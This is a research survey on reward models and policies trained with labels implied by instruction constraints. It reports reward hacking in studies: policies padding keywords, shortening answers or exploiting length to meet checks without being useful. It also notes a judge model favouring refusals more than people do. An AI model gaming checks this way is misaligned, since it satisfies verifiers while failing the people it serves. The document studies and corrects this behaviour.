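The table shows the RewardBench accuracy of Bradley–Terry reward models built on Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that also adds comparisons unrelated to the question.

| Training data | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original pairs | 79.1 | 97.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| RRM | 83.5 | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 |
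| Crome | 85.5 | 96.3 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 |

Most of Crome's lead over RRM comes from the safety questions. Crome did worse than RRM on Chat-Hard, where the wrong responses are harder to spot, and the same happened with a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B.

reWordBench is a more direct test for shortcuts because it rewrites RewardBench's pairs in ways that shouldn't affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. With Gemma-2-9B trained to compare two responses directly, Crome beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of rewriting. It also kept most of its lead when a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, did the rewriting for the training data. Reward models trained on the quality rewrites alone did worse on both benchmarks than those that also had neutral pairs.

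A developer could add neutral pairs to implied labels with little work, since unrelated instructions are easy to find and nobody has to write or judge anything new. But Srivastava and colleagues tested neutral pairs only on general preference data, and a tie isn't always the right label. If one of two off-topic answers is dangerous, people would still prefer the other.

**Mixing in human labels.** Human-labelled pairs can add variation in features that the constructed pairs keep constant. In the linear example, a single pair in which people prefer the accurate response moves $w_3$ off zero. RMBoost's pairs and MAPL's constraint comparisons both improved reward models when added to human-labelled pairs, though the results so far are small.

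Lai and colleagues and both November papers train on Code-Preference-Pairs together with human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3, but they keep the same mixture in all their comparisons, so their results don't show how much each dataset contributes. If annotators favour long responses, and responses written for stricter instructions are also longer, adding human pairs makes the reward model rely more on length as a shortcut. A developer would do better to choose human pairs in which the preferred response is often the shorter one.

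### What policies pick up from pairs

The evidence on how different the two responses in a pair should be comes from training policies rather than reward models. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that repaired violations step by step, trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 policy with DPO. The policy and a pool of other models wrote the responses, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored each one from 0 to 9.

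Pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 points worked best. On average, they beat pairs with a gap of 1 by 1.29 points and pairs with a gap of 4 or more by 5.42. The quality of the chosen response mattered more than the gap. Among pairs with similar gaps, those whose chosen response scored at least 8 beat those where it scored at most 6 by 9.35 points.

With a small gap, the scorer is more likely to have got the order wrong, while a large gap usually means that the responses differ in many ways, which gives the reward model more room to learn shortcuts. Dropping one constraint probably produces a small gap in overall quality, and contradicting a soft constraint probably produces a large one. But *AIR* measures the gap by a judge's overall score, not by the number of constraints, so its best range doesn't carry over directly. A small gap in overall quality is also less of a problem with implied labels,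 because a program can still check the commas.

He and colleagues also found a strong shortcut. If a response's source predicts whether it was chosen, the policy can lower its loss by learning to recognise the source. The researchers kept half of the responses from the policy and half from other models, and varied only which source supplied the chosen ones. When both sources supplied chosen responses, the policy averaged 29.4 over three tests. When every chosen response came from the policy and every rejected one from another model, it averaged 23.4. When the other models supplied every chosen response and the policy every rejected one, it averaged 15.9, below its score of 16.9 before training. In this last case, DPO also makes the policy's own writing less probable in general.

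A strong model that writes only the chosen responses creates the same problem. This may be why rejection sampling helped so little in Li and colleagues' comparison with CRPL. Methods like MuSC avoid this problem because one model writes both responses.

Checking every constraint with a program doesn't remove such shortcuts. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, which introduced IFBench, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) had five models answer the same prompts, then paired responses that satisfied every constraint with responses that violated at least one. DPO on these pairs lowered the Tülu 3 policy's IFEval score from 81.1 to 79.7 and raised its IFBench score from 25.5 to 29.3. One possible reason is that the models satisfied every constraint at very different rates, from 6% for a small Llama model to 26% for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The chosen responses would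 then tend to come from different models than the rejected ones.

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), a report on building a company's own language model, describes a model learning to use length as a shortcut. DPO on instruction-following data made its responses about 1.5 times as long without improving compliance.

### Training a policy hard on constraints

A developer can also use the verifier's result directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, without building pairs. If that reward counts only satisfied constraints, then in terms of the linear example, the weight on everything else is zero, and the rest of the answer can get worse without lowering the reward. A reward model trained only on implied labels for constraints could have the same effect.

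Pyatkin and colleagues trained the Tülu 3 policy this way on prompts with several constraints each. Its IFBench score rose from 25.5 to 44.6, but its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. One prompt posed a problem about flower prices and required certain keywords and at least 972 words. The policy kept repeating the keywords in bold and never solved the problem.

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of training in five settings, with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. A judge model rated each response from 1 to 10 on how well it answered the request, apart from the added constraints. Both groups also tried a second reward signal to protect quality. The last two columns are averages over the five settings.

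| Reward | IFBench, Pyatkin et al. | AlpacaEval 2, Pyatkin et al. | IFBench, Yoon et al. | Quality, Yoon et al. |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No training | 25.5 | 33.5 | 27.0 | 4.5 |
| Constraints only | 44.6 | 21.3 | 44.9 | 3.0 |
| Constraints and a second signal | 30 | 31.6 | 34.6 | 4.6 |

Some loss of quality is unavoidable when the judge ignores the constraints. A summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet, for example, will rarely be the best summary. Yoon and colleagues found that quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts where training turned a failure into a success. It also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the response satisfied the constraints both before and after training, even though the untrained policy had already produced better compliant answers.

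The policies often raised their reward by writing less. The smallest one cut its average response from 485 tokens to 152. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* reports the same pattern at a company that switched from DPO to verifier rewards, where the reward rose while responses became much shorter and less useful. Response length moved in opposite directions under the two kinds of training, though neither was meant to change it.

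Large commercial models have similar problems. Judges rated DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4." The rating fell to 2.00, even though the reply counts as a complete success on IFBench.

To protect response quality, Pyatkin and colleagues used a preference-trained reward model as the second signal. A response that satisfied some constraints earned a bonus of 1 if the reward model scored it above a threshold and lost 0.5 if not. This restored most of the AlpacaEval score but gave up about three quarters of the gain on IFBench.

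CALIF, a method from Yoon and colleagues, scores a response by its average log-probability per token given the request without its constraints. The untrained policy first answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them, and the scores of these two answers set a lower and an upper limit. During training, a response that satisfies any constraint gets a small bonus if its score falls between the limits, and a response above the upper limit gets no reward at all. The upper limit is necessary because the most probable text is often repetitive. When Yoon and colleagues simply rewarded high probability, the smallest policy's responses grew to 1,677 tokens and their quality fell to 1.9.

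CALIF kept quality at its original level but lost more than half of the gain on IFBench. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model did worse. For the smallest policy, a penalty large enough to preserve quality left an IFBench gain of less than one point, compared with 6.6 points for CALIF.

**Constraints unseen in training.** IFBench's types of constraint don't appear in the training data, so the gains there show that policies can apply what they learn to new constraints. *VerIF* (2025) also reports that training on five types of constraint improved most of the other types in IFEval. But when Pyatkin and colleagues trained on maximum lengths of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on 1 to 20, with similar shifts for other constraints, the policy consistently did worse than one trained on the tested range. Training on a wider range that included the tested values worked about as well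 as training on the tested range, and often better. Developers who build implied labels should therefore vary the numbers in the constraints widely.

Transfer to constraints that need judgement is much weaker. Yoon and colleagues tested their five policies on three benchmarks, which gave nine scores for each policy. Most of these scores cover more than programs can check. Training on constraints alone improved only 14 of the 45 results, while CALIF improved 40.

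Ren and colleagues' policies learned soft constraints from implied labels and wrote about as well after training as before. This result could be due to the mathematics and science problems in their training, the choice of test, or the reward for soft constraints such as style, which a string of keywords is unlikely to satisfy.

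## Where the implied order conflicts with human preference

DeepSeek V4 Pro's reply "No. 0 1 2 3 4." met the requirement for exactly five numbers, but most people would surely prefer a proper answer that contains six. An implied label would rank the five-number reply higher.

A simple condition describes when this happens. Let $q(y)$ be how much a person values response $y$ apart from the constraints, and let $v_k(y)$ be what its violation of constraint $k$ costs them, which is zero if $y$ satisfies $k$. The overall value is then

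$$U(y) = q(y) - \sum_k v_k(y).$$

With $y_c$ for the response that the implied label marks as chosen and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the person prefers the rejected response when

$$q(y_r) - q(y_c) > \sum_k v_k(y_r) - \sum_k v_k(y_c).$$

If the rejected response violates exactly one constraint and the chosen response violates none, the right-hand side is the value the person puts on that constraint. The person prefers the rejected response when the chosen one is worse in other qualities by more than this value.

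### Better content and worse violations

Suppose someone asks for a cat poem without commas and gets two poems. One has no commas but is stilted, and is worth 5 points to them. The other is lovely but has a single comma, and would be worth 8 points without that flaw. If the comma lowers its value by 1 point, they prefer the lovely poem. If they want to paste the poem into a spreadsheet file that uses commas to separate columns, the comma may lower its value by 6 points, and they would prefer the stilted poem.

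*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates similar trade-offs from users' choices between responses. When two responses are otherwise alike, a user with average tastes picks a perfectly accurate one over one that scores 7 out of 10 for accuracy only 57% of the time, and picks one that is one standard deviation longer 60% of the time. These figures correspond to Bradley–Terry score gaps of 0.28 and 0.41. If the two effects add up, the longer response with a 7 beats a perfect one of ordinary length 53% of the time. Large flaws are harder to outweigh, since a 7 beats a 3 in 73% of cases and users almost never pick a response that scores 0. Accuracy isn't the same as obeying a typed constraint, but small violations may well be easier to outweigh than large ones there too.

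Tastes also vary between users. In the same estimates, 46% dislike emoji, and 42% prefer a response without a table even though the average user slightly favours one. When a script adds "no tables" to a request, it therefore gives some users what they already wanted, while others would prefer a response that violates the constraint.

The order can also reverse because a yes-or-no check ignores how badly a response breaks a constraint. Suppose the instruction is "explain photosynthesis in at most 100 words, with a one-word title". One response has the title but runs to 600 words, and the other has 104 words but no title. Both break the limit and only the 600-word response has the title, so it dominates. Suppose the overrun lowers the reader's rating by 4 points for the long response and 0.2 for the short one, and the missing title lowers it by 1. The right-hand side of the condition is then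 0.2 + 1 − 4 = −2.8, so the reader prefers the short response even if the long one is somewhat better written.

Such cases seem to be common in at least one product. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) compares automatic scores with human verdicts on 2,000 pairs of result lists from Yuanbao Search. A model that scored each list against written criteria agreed with people on 79.3% of the pairs, up from 68.7% without the criteria. The paper attributes the disagreements to partial satisfaction (10% of all pairs), model errors (7%) and queries with unclear intent (4%). Splitting the criteria into finer ones accounted for 5 points of the agreement, which fits the idea that coarse checks lose information about severity. However, people were judging search results rather than written answers, and they judged them on set aspects such as usefulness and freshness.

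### Unequal importance

Someone with a nut allergy asks for a cake recipe without nuts, in fewer than 200 words and in British spelling. One response is free of nuts but has 230 words and American spelling. The other has almonds, 180 words and British spelling. The almond recipe satisfies two of the three constraints, so a label based on counting marks it as chosen.

Dominance doesn't rank the two recipes. When one response does dominate another, unequal importance among the constraints can't reverse the order by itself, but it can contribute to a reversal if the extra constraint matters so little that a slight difference in quality outweighs it.

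The benchmark CFBench, which many of the earlier experiments use, takes importance into account in one of its scores. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *CFBench*, divide the requirements of each instruction into primary and secondary ones. A response passes if it meets every primary requirement and

$$0.5 + 0.5A > 0.8,$$

where $A$ is its average score on the secondary requirements, so it has to meet more than 60% of those. Zhang and colleagues based the threshold on feedback from users about what they tolerate. GPT-4o satisfied every constraint in 65.3% of the instructions and passed by the weighted rule in 73.5%. About a quarter of its imperfect responses therefore had only flaws that users would supposedly accept.

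Weights don't always matter this much. In the search experiment, giving every criterion the same weight lowered agreement with people by only 0.3 points.

### What the person meant

Suppose someone asks for a one-sentence summary of a long email. One response is a single 90-word sentence held together by semicolons, and the other is two ten-word sentences. Only the first follows the instruction as written, but the person probably wanted something short.

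A literal reading of an instruction follows its words, while a *pragmatic* reading follows what its writer probably wants. The two readings can give different sets of acceptable responses. If "one sentence" means "very short", the 90-word sentence is unacceptable and the two short sentences are acceptable, so the implied label is backwards.

*Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) studied how people read odd instructions. Participants saw two sentences with a line of text between them and answered yes or no. The line was sometimes a question about whether the second sentence followed from the first, sometimes a different task, such as judging whether the two meant the same thing, and sometimes an irrelevant remark.

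The main experiment collected 597 responses from online workers, and Webson and colleagues excluded 93 participants who had answered suspiciously fast. People mostly did the task the line set, even an unexpected one. When the line was irrelevant, such as a complaint about inflections in Middle English, most judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. Nobody had asked them to do this, so they seem to have guessed at the purpose.

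A pilot study with students found more variety in how people read instructions. Each student answered 32 questions that had the same instruction between two sentences. One instruction asked whether the second sentence was grammatical, which it always was. A student who got no feedback began to suspect that "grammar" included whether the statement was valid given the text. Other students were told after each answer whether it was right, but not that the test was whether the second sentence followed from the first. One of them worked this out, while another never settled on a reading. Webson and colleagues conclude that some people read an instruction strictly, some read it loosely and some change their reading as they go. Only eight students got feedback, so the pilot can't show how common each habit is.

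This is harder with preference data because the annotator who compares two summaries usually didn't write the request and may read it differently from the person who did. The program that counts sentences always applies the request literally.

### False, harmful and impossible requests

A developer might loosen the instruction "explain how to clean mould with bleach, without any safety warnings" by dropping the last part. If the response to the looser instruction warns against mixing bleach with ammonia, the implied label marks the response without the warning as chosen. Similarly, if a request to explain why goldfish forget everything after three seconds adds "without questioning the claim", the label rejects a response that corrects the myth, even though that response is better for anyone who wants to know about goldfish.

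The person who asked may be happy with the compliant response, in which case the condition for a reversal holds only for other people, such as a flatmate who breathes the fumes.

Judges also disagree about when a model should refuse a request. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) estimates how much a response's chance of being preferred rises when it fulfills a potentially sensitive request instead of refusing it. The effect was about four percentage points lower with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge than with people. Other models were closer to the human figure. A developer who replaces implied labels with a model's verdicts to fix this kind of conflict may therefore train the policy to refuse more often than people would like.

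Some instructions contain constraints that can't all be met. Suppose someone wants a contract clause rewritten in plain English, in at most 20 words, with all nine of its conditions kept. One response uses 20 words and leaves out six conditions. Another keeps all nine and needs 80 words. A third explains that the word limit and the conditions can't both be met and asks which matters more. The first two responses are incomparable. Each dominates the third, which satisfies neither the word limit nor the requirement to keep every condition, but someone about to sign the contract might well prefer the third.

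In the CFBench paper, Zhang and colleagues describe contradictory constraints as common in logs of real requests and easy to overlook. *ConInstruct* (2025) tests how models handle them. When an instruction contains only a few conflicts, models mostly satisfy some of the constraints and break others, and they are more likely to follow a constraint that appears later. If a method adds constraints one at a time and a new constraint contradicts an old one, the model will probably follow the new one and break the old one. The label then reflects only the newly satisfied constraint, not the broken one.

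### IF-RewardBench

The dominance benchmark by Wen and colleagues comes close to measuring these conflicts because people reviewed every pair in it. They narrowed about 24,600 instructions from real applications and 14 existing benchmarks to 842, which average 5.4 constraints each. A little under half are single requests. The others are conversations with several turns or include a *system prompt*, in which a developer sets standing rules for the model.

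For each instruction, one of 16 models wrote eight responses. Test scripts or student annotators then recorded which constraints each response satisfied. The result is a *preference graph*, with an arrow from each response to every response that dominates it. The finished graphs contain 9,145 arrows, or about 11 per instruction.

Two reviewers then removed ambiguous arrows, such as those where the dominated response was better written or broke a shared constraint less badly. They also removed arrows between responses that differed greatly in style. About 3,700 arrows were removed in all, but Wen and colleagues don't report the number for each reason.

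They then tested 22 judge models in two ways. In one test, the judge got a checklist and decided whether a response satisfied each constraint. In the other, it compared whole responses, or scored them if it was a reward model. The table gives Kendall's tau between the judge's order and the arrows, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. The last column covers instructions in which the system prompt and the user often make conflicting demands.

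| Judge | With checklist | Whole responses | System–user conflicts, whole responses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 0.755 | – | – |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.609 | – | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 | 0.161 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.519 | 0.456 | 0.211 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 | −0.474 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.181 | 0.048 | −0.417 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | – | 0.133 | −0.489 |

Skywork-Reward-V2, the best of the dedicated reward models, had a tau of 0.133, which means it put only about 57% of the pairs in the right order. Judges were much better at recognising satisfied constraints than at spotting violations, and they fell furthest behind people on constraints about style and social situation. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably do better.

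When the system prompt conflicted with the user's request, 14 of the 16 judges did worse than chance because they preferred responses that obeyed the user. The benchmark counts this as an error because it ranks the developer's rules above the user's wishes. But a user who asks for English and gets French because of a hidden rule would probably agree with the judges.

Because of the cleaning, the benchmark can't measure how often people prefer the dominated response. Suppose they prefer it in 15 of 100 dominance pairs, and the reviewers remove those 15 along with 14 unclear ones. A judge that always follows the constraints and a judge that always agrees with people would disagree only on those 15 pairs, so both score 100% on the remaining 71.

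The share of pairs removed, 28.8%, doesn't measure how often the implied order conflicts with human preference, because it includes pairs that were merely unclear and the reviewers didn't record which response they would have chosen. Wen and colleagues had also discarded harmful instructions and those with inconsistent constraints before anyone compared responses.

To check whether a high benchmark score predicts usefulness, judges were also tested on 300 new instructions. Those that did well on the benchmark tended to pick better responses from sets of eight, but "better" again meant that the response satisfied more constraints. This all suits the benchmark's purpose, which is to test whether a judge can recognise compliance.

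### Does compliance predict what people choose?

No study seems to have recorded which of two responses satisfies more constraints, separately asked people which one they prefer overall, and reported how often the answers match, though several come close.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) estimated how much ten types of error lower people's ratings of a text. One group of crowdworkers marked the errors in 900 texts, mostly by language models, and another group rated the same texts from 1 to 5. One type of error was failing to meet a format or length requirement in the prompt. Six of the ten types lowered the rating, refusals the most and factual errors much less. The other four had no effect, but they were also very rare. The tasks were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, not instructions with long lists of constraints. The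 estimates describe average ratings, so they don't show how often compliance decides a choice between two responses.

Some benchmarks assume that people prefer correct responses. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) combine 16,038 human votes with pairs of correct and incorrect responses, including pairs in which only one response obeys its IFEval instruction. They assume that expert humans would always prefer the correct response. The best of 15 reward models and judges picked the compliant response in 64% of the IFEval pairs, compared with 52% for a baseline that goes by length. On mathematics the best result was 86%. The judges may have been bad at checking constraints, or the reward models may have learned little about them from human preference data.

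*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between scores on the two parts of this benchmark across 17 reward models. The correlation shows that some reward models are better all round, just as good students tend to do well in both history and physics. It isn't strong evidence that people prefer correct responses, because it doesn't show what they choose when a compliant response competes with a more attractive one.

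Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare checklists with overall judgement more directly in *JudgmentBench*. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good and intermediate answers to 30 legal tasks. Fifty-one lawyers then either scored the answers to each task they attempted against criteria written by legal experts or chose between the answers in pairs. The intended order of the answers is a kind of implied label, since it comes from the prompts and not from anyone's judgement.

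The lawyers' choices agreed with the intended order 66.9% of the time and their checklist scores 54.2% of the time, with ties counting as half. When the judgements on each task were pooled, the rank correlation with that order was 0.908 for choices and 0.150 for checklists. About three quarters of the comparisons on single criteria were ties, so the checklists missed much of the difference between the answers.

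Length explains part of the lawyers' advantage. Yang and colleagues had some of the lawyers judge 300 more pairs in which, this time, the other answer was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the preference above chance was associated with length. Removing that part would lower the 66.9% to roughly 56%, close to the checklist figure, although length may also affect checklist scores. No lawyer used both methods on the same task, so it is impossible to tell from the data how often a lawyer's own checklist and choice disagree.

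Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, show that stories can meet the same share of their requirements and still differ in quality. Six models wrote stories for 160 tasks, once with all the requirements at the start and once with the requirements spread over five to nine turns. In 180 of the 960 pairs, both stories met the same share of the requirements. In those pairs, model judges rated the stories written with all requirements upfront 0.24 points higher for structure and 0.36 points lower for originality on a five-point scale.

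For 30 pairs of stories, Singh and colleagues also asked one person per pair which story followed the constraints better and, separately, which was better written. This is the right kind of data, but they don't report how often the two answers agreed. Even if they had, the margin of error with 30 pairs would be about 18 percentage points.

Asking people for their reasons could help if the list of reasons included following the instructions. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,038 votes on data analyses that AI agents had done for the voters' own requests. Voters could tick reasons such as "more accurate" or "better charts", and they ticked "more complete" most often. The list had no option for following the instructions, so anyone who voted for that reason had to tick something else or write it in.

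### The less-is-better effect

People's choices also depend on whether they see the options together. Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, asked students how much they would pay for two sets of dinnerware. One had 24 intact pieces. The other had the same 24, plus seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones. The larger set is at least as good for any purpose, since the buyer can throw the broken pieces away. Hsee also compared a smaller serving of ice cream that overflowed a small cup with a larger serving in a bigger cup.

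| Options | Larger, seen alone | Smaller, seen alone | Larger, seen together | Smaller, seen together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 31 or 24 intact pieces of dinnerware | $23.25 | $32.69 | $32.03 | $29.70 |
| 8 or 7 ounces of ice cream | $1.66 | $2.26 | $1.85 | $1.56 |

Students shown only one option would pay more for the smaller one, while students shown both would pay more for the larger one. Hsee proposes that people who judge an option alone rely on features that are easy to evaluate, such as broken pieces or an overflowing cup. The number of intact pieces matters more, but it is hard to tell whether 31 is a lot without a comparison.

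*Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a talk at a SIPS psychology conference, describes a replication with 403 participants that again found the effect. The effect was somewhat weaker than in the original study for the dinnerware and less than half as large for the ice cream. There was also weaker evidence that people prefer the larger option when they see both.

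Text can have the same structure. Suppose an instruction asks for at least 30 tips on looking after a cat. One response gives 24 good tips, and the other gives the same 24 plus seven more good ones and nine weak ones. Only the longer list meets the constraint, but people who see it without the shorter one may rate it lower because the weak tips stand out.

If so, ratings of single responses will conflict with implied labels more often than side-by-side comparisons do. Users normally see one response at a time, so a developer who collects thumbs up and thumbs down from them should expect more of these conflicts than one who pays annotators to compare pairs.

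### Errors or preferences?

When people choose the less compliant response, the implied label may correct a mistake or override a preference.

Preferences that conflict with the implied order may be mistakes caused by inattention. Someone who typed a limit of 12 sentences thought about what they needed, while an annotator comparing two poems may not count the sentences. Hosking and colleagues checked texts carefully themselves and found that crowdworkers had missed factual errors and inconsistencies, especially in assertive texts. Assertiveness also correlated with the overall ratings at 0.68. If a confident tone makes people miss false statements, they will probably miss an extra sentence too.

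Annotators also don't suffer the consequences of a violation. They can enjoy a poem with a comma because the comma doesn't break their own spreadsheet. And in Hsee's experiments, the preference for the smaller dinnerware set disappeared when people could see both sets. A preference that disappears once people have the relevant facts is hard to defend. On this view, the label represents what the person would choose with full attention and knowledge of the consequences.

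On the other hand, people write instructions before seeing any response, so an instruction is only a guess about what will turn out well. Someone who asks for 100 words and gets a superb explanation in 110 may realise that the limit didn't matter. Nobody can list everything they want in advance, just as the legal experts' criteria missed much of what the lawyers noticed. Satisfying an instruction can therefore fail to serve the person who gave it, which is the practical side of Ross's paradox. And if a script added the constraint, enforcing it in the label doesn't protect anyone's considered judgement.

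Even the less-is-better effect can support this view. Hsee points out that people who saw only one set didn't knowingly prefer a worse option, and that people usually consume things one at a time. Hsee imagines a critic who reads two versions of a novel and recommends one, although readers, who will see only one version, would have enjoyed the other more. If the aim is for users to be happy with the response they get, judgements of single responses may be the better guide.

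Hsee and Zhang later argued more generally that side-by-side comparison exaggerates differences that people hardly notice afterwards. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of their experiments in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records the result as mixed. People who compared options overestimated how much happier they would be after selling 160 copies of a book instead of 80, but they didn't overestimate differences in kind.

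Which view is right probably depends on the pair. The less-is-better effect is a poor model for the stilted poem, because the larger dinnerware set loses nothing by having extra pieces, while the poem is worse to read without commas. The effect fits better when two poems differ only in a comma the reader overlooked.

A developer could tell these cases apart by pointing out the violation to the person who wrote the instruction and asking again. If that person switches to the compliant response, they had missed the violation and the implied label was right. Otherwise, they are making a trade-off that the label overrides. For a harmful request, the developer would also have to consider the people it could hurt, whatever the requester says. The roughly 3,700 pairs that Wen and colleagues' reviewers removed would be a good place to start, although the people who wrote those instructions may be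 hard to find.

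## How to find a reward model's blind spots

A developer can test a reward model on pairs built the same way as its training data. For example, they might drop "no commas" from 200 new instructions, have a model answer both versions, and count how often the reward model scores the response to the full instruction higher. A low count means the reward model hasn't learned the implied labels. A high count means it has, but the labels could still be wrong, because the test doesn't check them.

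Such a test can even rank two reward models in the wrong order. If people would reverse 10% of the implied labels, a reward model that reproduces every label scores 100% on the test, while one that always agrees with people scores 90%.

Only evidence from outside the construction can show that a label is wrong, and the main source of such evidence is people who compare the responses. Their choices add another verdict on each pair:

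| Implied label and people | Reward model | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agrees with both | No problem on this pair |
| Agree | Disagrees with both | It failed to learn a good label |
| Disagree | Agrees with the label | It has a blind spot that the data taught it |
| Disagree | Agrees with people | It didn't pick up a bad label |

Without the human choices, a reward model is scored as correct when it reproduces a blind spot from the data and as wrong when it avoids a bad label.

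### Checking how a score moves

Some failures can be found without human choices. Software testers often don't know a program's correct output, which they call the *oracle problem*. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) describes a way around it called *metamorphic testing*, first proposed in 1998. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be. For example, a program that squares numbers should give the same result for 37 and −37, whatever that result is. Once someone writes down such a relation, a computer can check it on millions of inputs.

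Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, divide the process into four steps. For a reward model and the full cat instruction, they could look like this:

1. Take a poem $y$ that satisfies the instruction $x$.
2. Add a comma to get $y'$.
3. Have the reward model score both poems.
4. Report a failure unless $r(x,y') < r(x,y)$.

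Nobody has to know what either score should be. Other relations predict no change. For example, renaming the cat shouldn't affect the score much.

*Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing reinforcement learning policies, notes that satisfying such a relation is necessary but not sufficient for a program to be correct. For example, a reward model whose scores depend only on commas passes the comma test every time.

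Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, measured how much these tests miss. They ran about 561,000 tests with 36 relations on three language models, using tasks with known correct answers. In about 27% of the tests, the original answer was wrong but the outputs satisfied the relation. In another 10%, the original answer was wrong and the outputs violated the relation. The tests therefore caught only about a quarter of the wrong original answers. In another 11% of all tests, the original answer was right but the outputs violated the relation, probably because the model got the altered input wrong.

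A violation isn't always a real fault either. When Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 violations by hand, only 62% were real faults. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes their software, reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task. The most common cause of false alarms was a change to the input that altered the text too much or too little.

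### SANE: relations made for one scorer

The right relation depends on what a score is supposed to measure. Adding relevant detail to a summary should lower its score for concision but may raise its score for coverage. So in *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026), an AI agent works out separate relations for each scorer. The scorers in the experiments are language models acting as judges.

The agent gets a description of what the judge should measure, its implementation and some example texts. It identifies what the judge must be able to do, then writes *recipes*, each of which combines a change to a text with its expected effect on the score. Six general requirements guide the recipes. For a judge that checks cat poems for commas, they might mean:

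| Requirement | Possible meaning for the comma judge |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Adding commas never raises the score |
| Subadditivity | Two flaws together cost no more than the sum of their separate costs |
| Repeatability | The same poem gets about the same score twice |
| Robustness | Renaming the cat makes little difference |
| Dynamic range | The scores are far enough apart to separate good poems from bad ones |
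| Calibration | The size of the score matches how well the poem complies |

For a toxicity judge, the agent took a neutral text about a neighbourhood programme and added a remark comparing a residents' association to a daycare room. The expected relation was

$$s_{\text{new}} \ge s_{\text{old}} - \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ allows for random variation in the scores. A judge that doesn't notice the insult gives both texts the same score and passes, so this relation can't detect a judge that ignores insults. To find that kind of blind spot, a tester has to require the score to rise.

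A violated relation counts against the judge only if the test itself is valid. Ludwick and Hsiao set three conditions, each with a value of 1 or 0:

- $A$: the rule fits the scorer's purpose
- $Z$: the text realises the intended change
- $I$: the expected relation applies to this particular text

A test case is valid if $J = A \cdot Z \cdot I = 1$, so the share of valid cases is a product:

$$P(J) = P(A)\,P(Z \mid A)\,P(I \mid A, Z).$$

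GPT-5.2 made each of these decisions three times, and the majority answer was used. Ludwick and Hsiao tested ten cases for each recipe that fitted its judge. If at least six were valid, they called the recipe and its valid cases a *validated family*.

An experiment compared SANE with the Judge Reliability Harness (JRH), an earlier tool with a fixed set of human-written recipes. Both tools used Claude Opus 5 to generate tests for five judges, which scored texts for faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity.

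| | SANE | JRH |
|---|---:|---:|
| Different recipes that fit a judge | 108 | 7 |
| Combinations of judge and recipe | 133 | 35 |
| Rule fits the purpose | 81.2% | 71.4% |
| Text realises the change, given a fitting rule | 70.8% | 86.0% |
| Relation applies, given both | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Valid cases overall | 56.8% | 60.6% |
| Validated families | 77 | 21 |
| Families that found a fault | 31 | 10 |
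| Rank correlation with human-labelled results | 0.852 | 0.100 |

SANE's tests were no more likely to be valid than JRH's, but there were many more of them. SANE found faults in all five judges, while JRH found none in the judges of professionalism and toxicity. SANE's advantage shrinks if all ten cases must be valid. It then has 22 validated families, 8 of which found a fault, while JRH has 14, 7 of which found one.

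Ludwick and Hsiao checked the faithfulness tests against outside evidence. They ranked 11 models by how often the models passed the tests, and again by how well they separated faithful from unfaithful summaries in 777 examples with human labels. SANE's ranking was close to the human-based one, while JRH's was almost unrelated to it. JRH's ranking was probably noisier because it used only 55 cases, compared with SANE's 165. JRH also gave similarly high pass rates to models of quite different quality.

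This comparison covers only faithfulness. For the other four criteria, a fault means that the judge violated a relation GPT-5.2 had accepted. If GPT-5.2 was wrong about the relation, the judge may have been right.

### The same conditions for implied labels

SANE's three conditions regroup the premises behind an implied label:

| Condition | For an implied label | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The rule fits the purpose | The stricter instruction implies the looser one, and the person wants the added constraint | A script added "no commas" at random |
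| The text realises the change | Only the chosen response satisfies the added constraint | Neither poem has a comma |
| The relation applies | The responses are otherwise about equally good | The comma-free poem is stilted |

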